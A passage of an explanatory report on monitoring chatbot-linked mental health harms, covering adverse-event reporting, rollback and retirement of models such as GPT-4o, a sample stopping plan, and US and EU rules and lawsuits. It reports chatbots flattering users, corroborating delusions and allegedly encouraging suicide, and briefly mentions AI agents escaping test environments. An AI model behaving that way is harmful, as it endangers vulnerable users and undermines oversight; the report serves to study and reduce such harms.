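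This case would probably rate no higher than "possible" on the scale that drug specialists use. The timing fits, but first episodes of mania also occur in young adults who don't use chatbots, and the student's recovery also followed a hospital stay and medication. Another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, treats the chatbot as one of several factors, and not the main one.

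Reports of harm are worth collecting even though, as the sceptics rightly say, they don't prove causation and there is little need yet for a new diagnosis. An adverse event doesn't have to be a new disease. Rofecoxib's victims, for example, had ordinary heart attacks. A chatbot that only worsens an existing illness can still put someone in hospital who would otherwise have coped at home. The transcripts and the experiments on sycophancy make such worsening plausible, but it is the sort of harm that spontaneous reports are worst at detecting.

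### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Much of the drug-safety approach also applies to chatbots. For example, disproportionality analysis could compare versions of a chatbot as it compares drugs. If 60 of 200 reports about one version mention delusions, compared with 80 of 800 reports about all other versions, the proportional reporting ratio is 3.

That calculation is possible only if reports identify the version. A patient can read the name of a drug on the box, but most users don't know which model they are talking to, and the Human Line Project's form for second-hand reports asked only which platform the person had used. Moore and colleagues couldn't identify the model for nine of their 19 participants, even with the transcripts. Versions also change quickly. Among the Human Line Project accounts that give a length of use, the median was 12 months. If a company replaced its default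 model every six weeks, a person would use about nine versions in that time.

There is also no doctor or pharmacist between the company and the user. A prescriber knows the patient's history and may notice a change, but a chatbot user may be the only person who knows about the conversations, and may not see anything wrong. In the Human Line Project study, 60% of second-hand accounts described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of first-hand ones. A system that accepts reports only from users will therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

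Outsiders don't know how many people were exposed, because companies publish total users but not how many people talk to a chatbot for hours about their beliefs and remain well. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives estimates of 25% to 50% for the share of people who use chatbots for their mental health, and notes that figures for patients are largely missing. Vanderbilt's 28 cases would be a rate of 52 per 100,000 users if 25% of its patients used chatbots, or 26 per 100,000 if 50% did.

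The count also depends on how harm is defined. Estimates of adverse events in psychotherapy with human therapists range from 3% to over 50%, according to *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), because researchers define and measure them differently. Anyone setting up a register for chatbots should therefore define harm before collecting reports.

Regulators weigh a drug's harms against benefits measured in trials. A register that collects only reports of harm will make any popular chatbot look bad, but the benefits of general chatbots are about as poorly documented as the harms. The Danish notes describe 32 patients with seemingly constructive uses and 38 with possible harm, without showing how much either group gained or lost.

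### What is easier with a chatbot

If a chatbot company records the version, system prompt and memory settings each user had on each date, a user who reports a problem needs to supply only the account and the approximate dates. Researchers can also link chat logs to medical files. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chats with their treatment records.

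Researchers can also use logs to repeat part of what happened without endangering anyone, which doctors often can't do with a suspect drug. Moore and colleagues sent harmed users' old conversations to newer models for DelusionEval.

Random assignment is an even greater advantage. Suppose a company gives an old and a new version to two random groups of equal size, and later receives 40 reports of serious harm, 28 about the new version and 12 about the old. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The company doesn't need to know how many people failed to report harm, or how many would have fallen ill anyway, as long as both apply equally to the two groups.

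That condition can fail because people are less likely to complain about a flattering version that has convinced them they are geniuses, which would make the version look safer than it is. Reports from relatives would reduce this bias. Staff should also decide whether a report is valid before they look up which version it concerns.

A company can also withdraw a version from everyone within about a day, whereas a drug regulator has to reach pharmacies, doctors and patients who still have tablets at home. This speed means a chatbot company can reasonably pause an update on weaker evidence, as the CDC did with RotaShield.

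### Proposals for a reporting system

*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a name for the events such a system would collect and defines them as unintended negative effects on thinking, emotions, behavior, relationships or mental health that follow the use of a digital system. The definition covers dependence and social withdrawal as well as psychosis, and doesn't assume that the technology caused them. The paper proposes classifying each event by symptoms, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. It would be best for the people who assess the reports to judge the mechanism, since a relative reporting the event can only guess at it.

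Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to record cases, researchers and developers to work out what went wrong and fix the model, and regulators to check that they do. They suggest adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which people already report side effects of medicines. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to health professionals, users and relatives. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), Frances and Ramos go further, calling for continuous surveillance and public reporting under a new regulator, with drug approval as the model.

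Companies have little reason to publicize harm, so a voluntary system would probably miss much of what they know. But a duty to report has to be narrow enough to work. If OpenAI had to report every user with possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would file about 29 million reports a year, based on its October 2025 estimate. That is nearly five times as many as the FDA used to process for all its products. A more sensible duty would cover serious outcomes that someone has told the company about, such as a death or a hospital admission. For other cases, Moore and colleagues suggest that companies share anonymized data with independent researchers, including data on borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

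Public incident databases mostly index news, and one entry can cover many people, so the number of entries is almost useless for estimating how many people were harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one of these databases. OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) is a single entry covering multiple reports and lawsuits, and OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers seven lawsuits. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* counts the whole Danish study as one incident. That entry also has an AI-generated label with the claim that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health, which the Danish researchers did not claim. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, from a separate project, includes OpenAI's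 estimates of how many users show signs of distress as part of a single incident.

Online forums can give an earlier warning. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analyzed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. People may write more frankly there because they are anonymous, but that also means nobody can check their stories or ask follow-up questions.

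### What a useful report contains

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists take a "technological history", with questions about which chatbots a patient uses, for how long and at what times of day. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* covers similar ground, including the reasons for use, attachment and the effect on daily life. With a few additions from drug safety, these questions give a minimum set of fields:

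| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Chatbot, account type, and dates of first and last use | The company can find the versions and settings involved |
| Consent to look up the account | Staff can check the version and any test group without relying on memory |
| Purpose, hours a day and use at night | These are the closest thing to a dose, and lost sleep may itself contribute to mania |
| When symptoms began and how they developed | Harm often builds over weeks, and symptoms may have come before heavy use |
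| Earlier illness, drugs, medicines and recent stress | Any of these may explain the illness |
| What the chatbot wrote, from the transcript if possible | A delusion about a chatbot is different from one that the chatbot encouraged |
| Outcome, and who confirmed it | A hospital record is stronger evidence than a recollection |
| What happened when the person stopped or resumed | Improvement or relapse can strengthen or weaken the suspicion |
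| Any benefits | Reports would otherwise record only one side |
| Who is reporting, where else they have reported, and how they heard of the form | Staff can remove duplicates and recognize the effect of publicity |

A report such as "ChatGPT made my brother psychotic last summer" is almost impossible to investigate. It would be easier to investigate if his sister wrote that he is 24, started using the free version in March and was chatting for six hours a night by mid-May. He stopped sleeping on June 2, began to see messages in license plates a week later and went into the hospital on June 20. He had smoked cannabis for years. In the hospital he had medication and no phone, and his belief in the messages faded within three weeks.

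An assessor would still call this case "possible", because the cannabis, the lost sleep and the treatment all complicate it. But with the brother's consent, the company could find out which version he used in early June, read what it wrote about the license plates, and check whether other people had reported the same version.

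## Rolling back, patching or retiring a model

Once staff suspect that an update is hurting people, they have six main ways to respond. The table lists them from fastest to slowest.

| Response | Usual time | What it can fix | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | Habits that an instruction can restrain, such as flattery | Other behavior in every chat |
| Switch off a feature, such as memory | Hours, if engineers have built a switch | Harm that builds up across chats | Useful context, including earlier signs of danger |
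| Route risky chats to another model | Hours if the router and a safer model exist, otherwise weeks or more | Bad replies to people whom a classifier recognizes | Continuity, because the chatbot's manner changes mid-conversation |
| Roll back | About a day | Faults that the update introduced | Improvements that came with the update |
| Retrain | Weeks to months | The tendency itself | Anything the new training changes by accident |
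| Retire the model | Two weeks to six months, with notice | All further exposure through the company's service | Attachments, routines and work that depend on the model |

A company can both patch a model and roll it back, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. A new prompt reaches all users at once, and staff have little time to test it. An instruction to avoid emotional language might stop the chatbot from encouraging one user's delusion, but it could also make the chatbot curt with a grieving one.

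When engineers switch off memory, the chatbot also loses any signs of danger from earlier chats, which is a less obvious drawback. Engineers should therefore be able to switch off ordinary memory while keeping the safety summaries.

Routing doesn't affect most users, but it depends on software that can fail. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the switcher that chose between its models broke for part of a day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Willison, 2025). Users complained about that fault, but people in crisis might not notice that a safety router had stopped working, so staff need to test it regularly.

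Routing messages to a different model can also feed a delusion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a user who described a companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". Someone who already believes that the chatbot is a captive mind may take the sudden change of voice as proof.

Retraining can remove a fault without these side effects, but it produces a new model that needs the full set of release tests. OpenAI greatly improved GPT-5.5 Instant's handling of self-harm within two months of the model's launch, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half of that gain in August.

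### Why a rollback needs a better version

A rollback helps only if the earlier version is safer. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back to GG, an earlier version that was also sycophantic. A rollback can also bring back old faults. Returning from GPT-5.6 Sol to the June version would have reduced bad replies about self-harm on the simulated test, but the June version made far more factual errors.

Staff should therefore choose the fallback version before a release and run it through the same tests as the new version, since scores from an old system card may not be comparable. They also have to keep it in service. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after its release, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company that takes half a year to discover a slowly developing harm may already have shut down every version that predates the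 problem.

Nobody can roll back an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can stop hosting the model, publish a warning and release a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies. It also doesn't control the system prompts used with those copies, and it usually can't tell who is using them. Publishing weights therefore calls for stronger evidence of safety than releasing an update that the developer can withdraw within a day.

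### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company wanted to spare people from choosing between models, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. OpenAI didn't present the removal as a safety measure, although the week before, in a post Willison quotes, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

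Thousands of users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon relented. The timeline below is based on OpenAI's notices and news reports.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model, and most users lose GPT-4o. |
| August 8 | Altman says that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan will be able to keep using GPT-4o. |
| About a week after launch | GPT-4o returns to the menu for all paying users. Altman promises "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reports. |
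| Late October | Altman says that GPT-4o harms some users but will stay available to paying adults for now. |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT. |
| February 13 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, except for custom versions that business and education customers have built. |
| April 3 | Those customers lose it too. |

Altman conceded in August that "suddenly deprecating old models" had been a mistake, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports. He had promised notice, and ChatGPT users, including people who had confided in GPT-4o every night, got 15 days before they lost the model. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) got three months' warning before they lost the chat version of GPT-4o on February 17. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods of three to six months for most API models, unless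 safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline.

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company did not mention harm, but people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal (as republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima) that officials had also found the model's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain.

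The 0.1% figure makes the model look less popular than it was. GPT-4o was available only to paying users, who had to select it in a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. OpenAI didn't say how many people used the model. Fortune (2026) estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal estimated that it could be hundreds of thousands.

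If OpenAI considered GPT-4o dangerous, it should have told its users. Someone who heard only that the model was unpopular had no reason to doubt its answers about their medication or marriage. But the evidence of danger was incomplete. The Human Line Project attributed most of its 300 cases to GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was the default model for more than a year, so it would probably account for many cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

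OpenAI also left GPT-4o in the API, where most users are developers. It currently plans to shut down the last text versions on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice instead of the six it promises in its policy for generally available models, and didn't explain why. GPT-4.1 has the same shutdown date, so GPT-4o's particular risks are probably not the reason.

The campaign has continued since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In October 2026, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, which he compared to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). This would spare OpenAI the cost of running the model and let researchers study it. But OpenAI could then no longer withdraw it, even from people whose delusions it had supported.

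### How removal can do harm

Some people depend on a chatbot to get through the day, whether or not that dependence is good for them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he cried when he heard it would be retired. A lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleges that the same model coached another user toward suicide. Both accounts could be true, since a model that users easily bond with can help some of them and endanger others.

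*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work and other tasks. Demands for rights or a say appeared in 52% of posts that called the change "forced" or used similar words, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such strong language, and all 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes that many other users were pleased with GPT-5.

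*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard study in which Julian De Freitas and his colleagues compared reactions in the 30 days before and after two updates, one to ChatGPT and one to the companion app Replika. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. Replika had removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The ChatGPT update was the launch of GPT-5.

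| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The percentages are shares of posts rather than people, and unhappy people may post more often. If 20 of every 100 posts about ChatGPT were negative and the same unhappy users then posted twice as much, the negative share would rise to 40 of 120, or 33%, with no more people unhappy. To explain the Replika increase this way, unhappy users would have had to post about four times as much. The researchers didn't assess anyone clinically, and Reddit users aren't typical of all users.

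After Replika's 2023 update, the company's founder announced that the new filters were "here to stay", as the blogger giovanh (2023) recounts. Users were so distressed that the Replika forum pinned a list of suicide hotlines, according to TheGamer. In one of the 18 severe cases that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected, a man developed delusional grief after a chatbot service changed, and he became aggressive toward his family and the police. The chatbot in that case was not necessarily Replika.

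Such reactions also occur outside companion apps and with models other than GPT-4o. In November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, a model only a few months old, some users called the change "painful" (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

### Notice or speed?

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to find posts about the end of a relationship with a chatbot, and read about 800 of them closely. People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to restore their companion, and one described being "addicted" to the cycle. People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find it easier to move on. This finding is tentative because they may have been more ready to leave, and the paper's summary table lists repeated attempts to fix the companion in this group too.

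The researchers recommend a gradual transition in which both models stay available for a while and users can export old conversations. They also suggest that the companion itself could mention the coming change. That seems risky for people who believe the chatbot is conscious, because a farewell may convince them that someone is dying. A notice from the company that gives the date would be safer.

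No experiment has tested how much advance notice helps users. GPT-5's launch, which OpenAI had announced, shifted users' mood less than Replika's abrupt change did. But the two products attract different users, and OpenAI hadn't warned people that it would remove GPT-4o.

Notice also costs something when the model is dangerous, because people go on using it. The longest notice worth giving is roughly:

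weeks of notice = serious episodes that notice prevents / additional serious episodes the model causes each week

Suppose removing a model overnight would push 30 people into a serious crisis, and advance notice would halve this to 15. If the model causes five additional episodes a week, up to three weeks' notice does more good than harm. At 50 a week, that limit falls to about two days. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real model, so a company that sets a retirement date is implicitly guessing them.

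Withdrawing an update is easiest on users in the first days after release, before they have grown attached to it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew over four weeks, so a month's delay makes withdrawal harder. If a model has been in use for longer and the danger is moderate, the company can close it to new users at once, add safeguards for existing users and set a firm end date. In August 2025 OpenAI instead limited access to paying users. This protects people poorly, because those who depend most on a model may be the most willing to pay for it.

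### A stopping plan for an imaginary update

A plan written before release lets staff act at night or over a weekend without first arguing about how much harm is too much. Suppose the invented company with 100 million weekly users has repeated its self-harm test with good results, and now releases its warmer model to 1% of them, or one million people. A random group of another million stays on the old model. About 1,500 people in this comparison group show signs of emotional reliance each week. The company has decided to tolerate at most 300 more than that each week in the group using the new model.

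| Trigger | Action | Who may act alone | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 to 480 more people per million show signs of reliance with the new version | Stop the expansion; clinicians read a sample of flagged chats | Any safety engineer on duty | One hour to stop. Roll back if the question is still open after 7 days |
| More than 480 more people per million | Roll back | The head of safety or a deputy | One hour to start, 24 hours to finish |
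| At least 9 of the first 10 reports of serious harm concern the new version | Roll back | The head of safety or a deputy | One hour to start, 24 hours to finish |
| A clinician confirms that the new version gave self-harm instructions or urged someone to act on a delusion | Stop the expansion; change the prompt or route similar chats to the old version | The clinician on duty | 6 hours. Roll back if tests don't show within 48 hours that the fix works |
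| The crisis-line message fails in more than 1 of 50 test chats | Stop the expansion and repair it | Any safety engineer on duty | 24 hours, then roll back |

The limits of 130 and 480 apply to a full week of data. Because staff check the results every day, they use a sequential test with a margin of about three standard errors. If 1,980 people show signs with the new version, 480 more than in the comparison group, the margin is:

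3 × √(1,500 + 1,980) = 177

The true increase is then probably at least 303, just over the limit of 300. If the observed increase is 130 people, the margin is 168, so the true increase is probably at most 298. For observed increases between these two, the data don't show whether the true increase is over the limit, and under the plan, continued doubt is a reason to roll back the update.

The trigger based on reports of harm also allows for chance. If the versions were equally safe, the new one would account for 9 or more of the first 10 reports only about 1% of the time.

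One person can stop the rollout, but restarting it requires both the head of safety and a clinician who didn't work on the update. The rule for restarting is stricter because a wrong restart exposes people to the harm again, while an unnecessary stop delays an improvement by a few days. The head of product may object to a stop in writing but can't overrule it.

Within a day of a rollback, everyone who had the new version gets a message such as this:

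> We have switched you back to an earlier version because the newer one sometimes encouraged people to rely on it too much. Your conversations are still here, but replies may sound different. If the newer version advised you to change your medication or cut off contact with someone, please talk to a doctor or a person you trust before acting on it. If this change is upsetting, you can find people to talk to here.

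Staff check the fix by rerunning the tests that revealed the fault. They also test the replacement on conversations that began with the faulty version, because it may imitate the bad replies still in those chats.

Staff also keep comparing the two groups of a million users. Comparing this week with last week could mislead, because an alarm tends to go off when a count is unusually high, and the next count will often be lower by chance alone. After a prompt change, the increase over the comparison group should fall below 130 per million. After a rollback, both groups have the same model, so any remaining difference comes from harm that has outlasted the update or from distress at losing it. Staff follow both groups for at least eight more weeks, and clinicians read a sample of flagged chats to tell lasting harm from distress at the loss.

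## What courts, regulators and independent testers can demand

No US or EU law requires a company to get approval for the psychological safety of a general-purpose chatbot before updating it. Outsiders can question the company, sue it, or test the product once people are using it. From July 2027, California will require a written assessment of the risks to children before each substantial update. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

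| Rule or agency | Testing before release | Reporting after release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission orders, 2025 | No | One sworn report on past tests and monitoring | Findings expected in 2027 |
| California SB 243 | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Reports start July 1, 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | A risk assessment covering users under 18 | Audit summaries, but no regular counts of harm | Starts July 1, 2027; first audits due by 2029 |
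| New York companion law | No | No | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Only for large-scale risks from the most capable models | Serious incidents with those models | In force |
| Food and Drug Administration | Only for chatbots sold as medical devices | Only for those devices | No chatbot authorized for mental health care |

### The questions the FTC asked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that such orders let the agency study an industry without pursuing a case against anyone. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pressed for the study partly because of reports that employees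 had warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers the period since January 2022. For the first version of each product and every materially different update, the company had to state under oath:

- which harms it looked for, and how it chose them
- the main metrics and thresholds it used
- which safeguards it considered, and why it rejected any of them
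- the job title of whoever approved the release
- how it looked for harm afterwards, for example with classifiers, human reviewers or complaints.

OpenAI's answers should therefore cover HH, the flattering version it withdrew in April 2025. The FTC also asked how many minutes a day people spend with each product, including the heaviest 5% of users in each age group. Researchers who study reports of harm lack this kind of information about exposure.

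But a company had to describe only the tests it had done. A company that had never measured emotional reliance could say so and still comply. The FTC will publish confidential answers only in aggregate or anonymous form, so readers may never learn which company used which threshold.

In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year". Such studies usually take about five years, so that would be quick, but OpenAI has already replaced its default model several times since the orders went out. Ferguson also said he wanted to understand the market before suing anyone.

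The agency has since confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It opened the investigation in the summer of 2026, amid reports of AI agents escaping their test environments and carrying out cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the investigation covers psychological harm.

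### California's count of crisis referrals

California's first companion chatbot law, signed in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably falls under the law, since many people use it for company as well as work.

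*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires companies to have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and to publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 1, 2027, companies must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report describing their protocols and listing the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year.

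That number will be hard to interpret. Suppose 100,000 people a year write suicidal messages to a chatbot, and an update raises the share who get a referral from 60% to 90%. The number of referrals rises from 60,000 to 90,000, although the chatbot has become safer. More false alarms would also raise the number. And a yearly total combines every version in use that year, so nobody can use it to judge a particular version.

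An earlier draft of the law was more useful. It required regular outside audits and data on how often suicidal thoughts came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised them, according to a California State Assembly analysis from July 2025. Neither requirement is in the final law. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

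### Adam's Law: an assessment before each substantial update

In September 2026 Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the law grew out of a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI dropped in favor of legislation. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

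From July 1, 2027, the final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a company that lets minors use its companion chatbot to assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. The company must summarize its test results for each kind of harm, explain its methods, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The harms include severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm.

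The law also covers several behaviors that can make an update harmful. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging the child from taking breaks or claiming to be conscious. By default, memory between conversations is off and a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the safeguards to everyone, so some adults may benefit too.

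Companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million need an independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. After the first audit, they also need one before releasing any substantial update whose risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This pre-release audit comes closest to an outside check on a release decision, but the company determines whether it is required by judging whether the update is substantial and whether it increases the risk.

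OpenAI's past releases show how much depends on those judgments. The company had expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it might have concluded that no assessment was necessary. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the self-harm score fell on the test with simulated users but rose slightly on the test for users under 18. OpenAI could have cited the second result to argue that the risk to children hadn't increased, and the law sets no pass mark that would settle such a dispute.

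The final version is weaker than earlier ones in other ways too. Legislators dropped a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk to minors, the automatic filing of full audit reports with the state's Attorney General, and a yearly public report on the audits, according to the successive summaries that CalMatters (2026) collected. The Attorney General will instead get a summary and can demand the full report only for cause. The public will see a "high-level summary" on the company's website.

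The penalties could still be large. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over missing safeguards such as the time limits, but only prosecutors can sue a company for skipping the risk assessment.

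### New York, other states and Congress

New York's law requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the person to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Companies must also remind people at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Mondaq, *State Companion Bot Laws*).

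New York's AI companion law may not cover ChatGPT. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for research, technical assistance or efficiency. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is such a system, and a court would have to look at how the company markets ChatGPT and how it behaves.

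At least seven states had passed rules on chatbots and minors by June 2026, MLex reported. In April the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, though its members expected it to struggle in the full Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order can't cancel those laws by itself, so companies still have to prepare for them.

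### Europe's AI Act and the FDA

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Companies must also tell people that they are talking to a machine, a duty discussed in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). Neither rule requires a company to test whether an update makes people more dependent or delusional.

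Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate "systemic risks", meaning risks with large-scale effects, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A death linked to a chatbot could count as a serious incident, but it is less clear that a small rise in emotional reliance would count as a systemic risk, even if it affected hundreds of thousands of people.

European privacy law has had more visible effects on companion apps. Mills reports that Italy raised the concerns that preceded Replika's 2023 update and later fined the company €5 million.

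In the United States, the FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. According to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit office, the FDA has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review, but the designation doesn't guarantee authorization.

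A small company may therefore need the FDA's permission to sell a chatbot for treating depression, but OpenAI doesn't need it for ChatGPT, which far more people use for emotional support, unless it markets ChatGPT as treatment. There is a similar gap in Illinois's 2025 law, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, written for Undark by two researchers at the institute Data & Society, points out that most people turn to general-purpose chatbots outside any clinic.

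### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. Seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 include similar claims that it ignored internal warnings. A complaint presents only the evidence that one side has selected.

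OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company argues that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context, and that the court should also consider his mental health and circumstances. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and reported in December 2025 that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to compare the two accounts with what ChatGPT wrote.

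MLex reports that by June 2026 families had brought at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, and Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and Altman. Mills reports that five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms were settled. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused the death.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death proceed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. This early ruling didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused his death. A California law announced alongside SB 243 now prevents companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously (Governor of California, 2025).

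Causation remains the hardest thing to prove. A plaintiff in a US civil case usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an update multiplies the risk of a psychotic episode by 1.8. By the formula used for drugs, it accounts for 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, of the episodes among its users. Because that is below 50%, every plaintiff would lose on statistics alone. Transcripts can change the probability in an individual case, for example if they show the chatbot urging someone to stop taking medication.

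Courts can also make a company hand over internal documents or change a product, but they act slowly, and a lawsuit doesn't stop a release unless a judge orders it. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI over medical advice that he says GPT-4o gave him a year earlier, before he nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs. He asked the court to withdraw GPT-4o and to halt a new feature, Health in ChatGPT, until independent auditors verified that it was safe. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the feature the next day.

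### Independent tests and outside auditors

Outside testers can open an account without anyone's permission. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute compared ChatGPT before and after the launch, and in October it published its assessment, rating the product an "unacceptable risk".

In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that parents would expect three things from OpenAI's announcements: an alert if their child was in trouble, a chatbot that didn't act like a friend, and help with learning instead of finished homework. He said the new teen mode behaved much like the old ChatGPT on all three. OpenAI says the mode has stronger built-in protections and that its work on the mode puts teen safety first.

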